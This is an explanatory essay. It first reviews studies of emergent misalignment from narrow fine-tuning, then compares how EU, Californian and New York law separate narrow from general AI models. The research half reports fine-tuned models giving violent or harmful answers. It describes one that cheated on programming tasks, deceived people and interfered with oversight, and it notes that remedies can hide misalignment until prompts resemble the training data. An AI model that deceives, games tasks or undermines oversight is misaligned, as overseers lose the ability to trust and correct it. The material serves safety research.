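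These results count strongly against one fixed evil character that takes over regardless of the training data. They are weaker evidence against the milder idea that models contain several harmful dispositions, and that training strengthens whichever is nearest to the data. Wang and colleagues had themselves found different mixtures of features after training on different datasets. The −0.73 also somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, although the researchers found the pattern in many layers. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the questions closest to the data also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer.

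How broad the effect is depends partly on whether one measures narrowness by subject or by format. Soligo said in reply to a comment that her group counts domains by subject. If a model trains on wrong advice about vitamins and then talks about ruling the world, the subject has changed a great deal, but the format has hardly changed, because both cases involve open questions in a chat that call for advice or opinions.

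### Models that resist, and results that wobble

Schreiber and Goldstein carried out the largest replication with insecure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They asked models to finish 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code wrote that the speaker would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

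This seems to conflict with Turner's results on small models, but Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code, which usually has the weaker effect. They also counted a model as misaligned only if it was significantly worse than a copy fine-tuned on secure code. This comparison is stricter and probably fairer, since any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a little. With medical data, they again found that larger models were more susceptible.

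Small properties of the data can have large effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a study of which training examples cause misalignment, reports that removing 20% of the harmful examples could lower the rate of misaligned answers by five percentage points or raise it by ten, depending on which examples the researchers removed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this quick recovery largely disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths of the good and bad answers.

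The cause also remains in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark, lists explanations based on a persona, the intention that the data imply, and the training process. It calls the question open, partly because researchers have used such different models and datasets that nobody can test the explanations against each other. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of the safety training that models receive before release, but this looks wrong because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had received no such training.

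### Cures that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code went back to normal after further training on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well. When they mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared at about 25% bad data for health advice and about 75% for code.

A developer could also stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the open models had learned 93% of the coding skill, on average, before any significant misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues were doubtful about this remedy because the smaller model they studied was still improving at coding after misalignment had begun. The newer study covers more models, but its evidence for early stopping comes from only seven training runs, and in two of them stopping early would have meant losing more than a tenth of the skill.

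A model may also pass a standard test after it has begun to change. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data were bad, although the model still passed every test. Soligo and Turner saw something similar when they made their penalty too weak. The model seemed misaligned only on the narrow task, but it became broadly misaligned when they scaled up the change training had made to its weights.

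*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies for the misalignment that fine-tuning on bad data can cause: diluting the bad data, adding good training afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training data asking for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. All three could make a model look safe on ordinary questions, but the misalignment came back when a question resembled the original training data. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their own remedy, stopping training early, with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. One model whose training was stopped early resisted them about as well as its secure counterpart, while another behaved like the fully trained version.

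### What a narrow dataset tells a developer

A general model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can still accept any text it could before. If a developer fine-tunes one on 6,000 medical answers, users can still ask it about money or politics, and the fine-tuning data don't show how it will answer.

The content of the examples predicts broad misalignment better than their narrowness does. Secure code, correct advice and ordinary number sequences rarely produced it, although they were as narrow as the harmful versions. A company that fine-tunes a translator on good translations therefore has little reason to expect this effect. A translator that answers its source text instead of translating it has a different problem, left over from its training as an assistant. The risk is greater where the examples unintentionally reward bad conduct. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming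 tasks. It passed their main test of misalignment, but it deceived people more and interfered more with oversight.

The most useful check for a developer is to fine-tune a second copy on correct answers, using data of the same size and format, as the researchers did, and compare the two models on subjects absent from the data. The questions should be asked both in the format of the training data and in ordinary language. If a service learned to return structured data for another program, the developer should ask it about something unrelated and require the answer in that structure. In the experiments with code, this change of format alone revealed misalignment in some models that had seemed unaffected.

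A developer can also narrow the inputs by filtering out questions on other subjects before they reach the model. Suppose a medical service receives 100,000 messages a day, 1% of them off-topic, and the model answers 6% of those harmfully. That makes 60 harmful answers a day. A filter that catches 95% of off-topic messages reduces this to three. It does not prevent bad answers to medical questions. Those questions are the closest to the training data, so if Li and colleagues are right, the model's answers to them are the most likely to change.

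## Narrow and general in European and Californian law

A company can sell a fine-tuned general model as a medical service even though the model still answers questions on other subjects. Lawmakers who want special rules for general models therefore have to decide whether to define them by their training, their abilities, or the use their maker advertises. The European Union (EU) and California chose differently, and the EU uses one measure for models and another for the products companies build on them.

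### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 3(63) defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its maker puts it on the market. The maker must document the model for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

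The definition depends on what a model can do, so calling a model a medical assistant does not make it narrow. But the definition does not specify when two tasks are distinct. A translator that covers ten languages performs one task if all translation counts together, and 90 if each ordered pair of languages counts separately. Hubinger and colleagues had the same trouble deciding what counts as an instance.

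The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject the idea of a precise list of tasks as infeasible. They offer an indicative test instead, with two conditions:

- Training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. Program code counts as text.

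The first condition comes from a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission found that 10²³ FLOP was typical for training a model of that size. Its consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because it considered its smaller reference models, which came from academic groups and non-profits, unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This reason concerns who trains the smaller models and does not show that they are less general.

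Training compute grows with model size and the amount of training data. For transformers, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. By this rule, a model with a billion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 14 billion weights, the size of the translator Algharb, reaches it after about 1.2 trillion.

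Training a translation model from scratch could take far less compute than the threshold. Suppose a network has 278 million weights, like Google's early network for 12 language pairs, and trains on 50 million sentence pairs of 50 tokens each, going through them ten times. That takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/2,400 of the threshold. In practice, the compute condition therefore does a lot to distinguish translation models adapted from general models from those trained only to translate. The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality.

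The second condition concerns output format. The Commission justifies it by saying that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Drexler, by contrast, found it reassuring that a translation system outputs only text.

At least 201 models had used that much compute by July 2025, and another 126 possibly had, according to Epoch AI figures in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*. Some of these models may be narrow, because the count is based only on compute.

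### Narrow models above the threshold

A model that meets both conditions can still fall outside the definition if it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails the test can fall inside if it can. The European Commission illustrates this with models that each used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Result of the test | Conclusion if the model does nothing else well |
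|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | General | Narrow |
| Turns text into speech | General | Narrow |
| Increases the resolution of images | General | Narrow |
| Fills in damaged parts of images | General | Narrow |
| Writes music, with sung lyrics | General | Narrow |
| Makes sound effects, with poor speech | General | Narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | Not general | Narrow |
| Models weather or physical systems | Not general | Narrow |

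By contrast, a language model that used the same 10²⁴ FLOP to learn from a broad range of internet text is probably general-purpose.

The examples of image repair do not quite fit the test, because software that sharpens a photograph starts from an image, but the condition covers making images from text. The Commission seems to have applied the condition more loosely than it wrote it, although this does not affect the outcome.

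Transcription is the most informative case because the Commission calls it narrow even though its inputs include speech on any subject. Every recording needs its own transcript, so the number of mappings is unlimited. A good transcriber also needs some knowledge of the world, for example to tell "the prophets rose" from "the profits rose". The Commission's classification suggests that it counts kinds of job and ignores the variety within each one.

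The Commission's guidelines put playing chess or video games into a single "narrow set of tasks", although a network that played 300 video games would have to cope with 300 sets of rules. It is unclear whether the Commission had in mind a network that plays one game or one that plays hundreds.

### Narrow procedural tasks

The AI Act also uses the word "narrow" for finished products, which it calls AI systems. A system can be *high-risk* because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. Its purpose can also make it high-risk, and National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists the eight areas in which this can happen: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The provider of a high-risk system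 has to manage its risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the law and register it in an EU database.

Article 6(3) exempts systems in those eight areas if they do not pose a significant risk of harm. A provider can declare that its own system is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions, one of which is that the system performs a "narrow procedural task". The examples in recital 53, in the preamble, are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates among a large number of applications.

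The other conditions cover systems that improve work a person has already finished, that look for departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or that only prepare for an assessment. The recital gives translating initial documents as an example of preparation.

Suppose a council uses one system to find people who have applied for housing benefit twice, and another to rank applicants by how likely they are to need help. The council could build both on the same language model, and both would read the same forms. Finding duplicates saves the staff some reading, but it is a narrow task because it has little influence on who gets the money, whereas the ranking influences that decision a great deal. This kind of narrowness is closest to objective scope, in particular to the effects that a system may have.

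The exemption does not apply to *profiling*, so a system that profiles people for a purpose in one of the eight areas is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person, for example their health, reliability or financial situation. An employer's system that sorts job applications by the language they are written in would probably qualify as procedural. If it sorted applicants into reliable and unreliable, it would be profiling. Both versions read an application and return one label, so neither input domain nor output format explains why the law treats them differently.

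### What the provider advertises

In May 2026 the European Commission published three sets of draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Under the general principles in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose matters, and it is determined by what the provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

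If the materials present a general system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including them. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough when the advertising promotes them. A buyer can also change a system's status. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation that uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose, or creates an agent to sift CVs, can take on the provider's duties.

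Companies might try to avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into small parts, each with a procedural task. The draft mostly prevents this, even for groups of agents that work together. According to Freshfields, parts can stay outside the category only if they are truly separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The draft thus addresses Drexler's worry about joining safe components by classifying the combination. This works when the combination has a stated purpose in one of the eight areas, but a collection of services that nobody advertised for any particular purpose would be harder to classify.

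The guidelines are still a draft and are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) still expects national authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark. It gives 23 June as the end of the consultation, while the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* gives 23 July and expects the final version by the end of 2026.

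There is time because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties. The duties for the eight areas will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the duties for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are *foundation models* trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's indicative figure. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Act sets three conditions for a foundation model: its training data are broad, its developer designed it for "generality of output", and it is "adaptable" to many different tasks.

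This comes closer than the EU's definition to separating the measures of a task. Breadth of training data describes the input domain, as seen in training. Generality of output resembles a broad output format, although the phrase could also refer to a text's subject. The range of tasks is the EU's measure.

A model has to meet all three conditions, so failing any one of them excludes it. A genomic model trained only on DNA might be adaptable to many jobs in biology, but a developer could argue that its data are not broad. Forecasts about pathogen design show that such a model could be dangerous. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) recognises a related gap in its findings, which acknowledge that smaller companies' foundation models, or models behind the frontier, may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk.

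Under the EU's definition, a model is general if it is capable of many tasks today, whatever its developer intended. In California's definition, "designed" brings in the developer's intention, and "adaptable" includes what the model could do after more training. A model with unplanned abilities would therefore count as general under the EU's definition but might not under California's.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely tracks California's, with a few important differences. Its definition of a frontier model matches California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives it as a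 foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Since New York copied that definition, it probably also uses California's definition of a foundation model, with the same three conditions.

Both states focus mainly on large companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California applies its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer's revenue does not indicate how narrow its model is.

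### Three systems under the rules

Take a translation-only model, a coding model and a chess network, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. None of them is a frontier model in California or New York, because they are a hundred times below the threshold. The remaining verdicts, some of which are uncertain, differ:

| System | General-purpose model in the EU? | High-risk system in the EU? | Foundation model in California? |
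|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-only model | No, if translating is all it does well | Depends on use, with an exemption for preparatory translation | Probably not |
| Coding model | Probably | Depends on use and on how the provider presents it | Probably, if it trained on ordinary text as well as code |
| Chess network | No | No, in ordinary use | No |

The translator meets both of the EU's indicative conditions because it produces text and exceeds the compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss translation, but it resembles transcription closely enough for the same exception to apply. The translator's classification then depends on its range of tasks rather than its output format.

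The exception is much harder to claim for a translator that began as a general model, because it may still be competent at many other tasks. If the company that built the general model also does the fine-tuning, the question may not arise, since the European Commission treats a provider's later changes as stages in the life of one model. Two translators could therefore produce the same French sentences but differ in legal status because their makers built them differently. In California, a translator trained from scratch would probably not meet the condition on generality of output, even if it had learned from a large share of the web.

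Whether the coding model is narrow depends on what counts as "distinct tasks", which is unclear. The model is narrow if writing code is one task, like transcribing speech, but if the tasks are the things its programs do, it has as wide a range as almost any software. The Commission's comments on language make the second view more likely, since code counts as text and most coding models also accept requests in ordinary language. The argument for the exception would be stronger for a model that only turns questions into database queries.

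California's conditions apply differently to the coding model. A model trained only on code could fail the condition on broad data, and its developer might argue that program text is too uniform to count as general output. Few developers would succeed with this argument for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, because a company that spends so much on training usually wants a model that can do more than write code.

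The chess network does not count as general-purpose under the EU's test because it outputs a move, and a thousand times more training would not change that. The output format decides the classification, so no one has to examine what the network can do.

The high-risk rules reverse some of these results because they depend on a system's purpose, which can change while the model stays the same. A translation app for tourists is outside all eight areas. A system that translates an asylum seeker's documents before an official reads them falls within one, but may be exempt as preparatory work. If the same system also estimated whether the applicant was telling the truth, it would be high-risk. A coding agent sold as a tool for any office job, without consistent limits, could be high-risk because office jobs include choosing whom to hire. The chess network could also be high-risk if a school used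 it to score applicants' games and decide admissions.

### Measures that regulators can observe

None of these rules depends on how varied the required solutions are. The range of tasks is a different measure, because one task can require many procedures. Chollet's grid puzzles would presumably be a single task in law, although each puzzle has a new rule. Adding columns of figures and sorting lists would be two tasks, each needing only one short procedure.

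Regulators have practical reasons to avoid this measure. The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", because many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them. A company can estimate training compute before it starts, and one that expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, may have to notify the Commission before training ends. It is also easy to check whether a model returns text or what an advertisement says. But researchers needed six years to get from the first signs of planning in the Sokoban networks to a detailed account of how one of them works, and they still disagree about whether to call it search. A company could not base its legal duties on such a slow and disputed analysis, and a court would struggle to review it.

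Training compute is observable, but it may be a poor guide to which models contain learned optimizers. If the simplest version of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model is right, extra training effort does not increase learned search on a task with little variety, so a compute threshold would identify the models that were expensive to train, but not those most likely to search. Lawmakers also had other worries, such as misuse and the number of people a model affects, and compute is a more sensible guide to those.

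The Commission has left room to change its approach and may later use benchmarks, which would measure a model's abilities more directly than compute does. A benchmark could show, for example, whether a model fine-tuned for translation can still write essays. Someone would still have to choose the benchmark's tasks and decide whether translating 90 language pairs counts as one task or 90.
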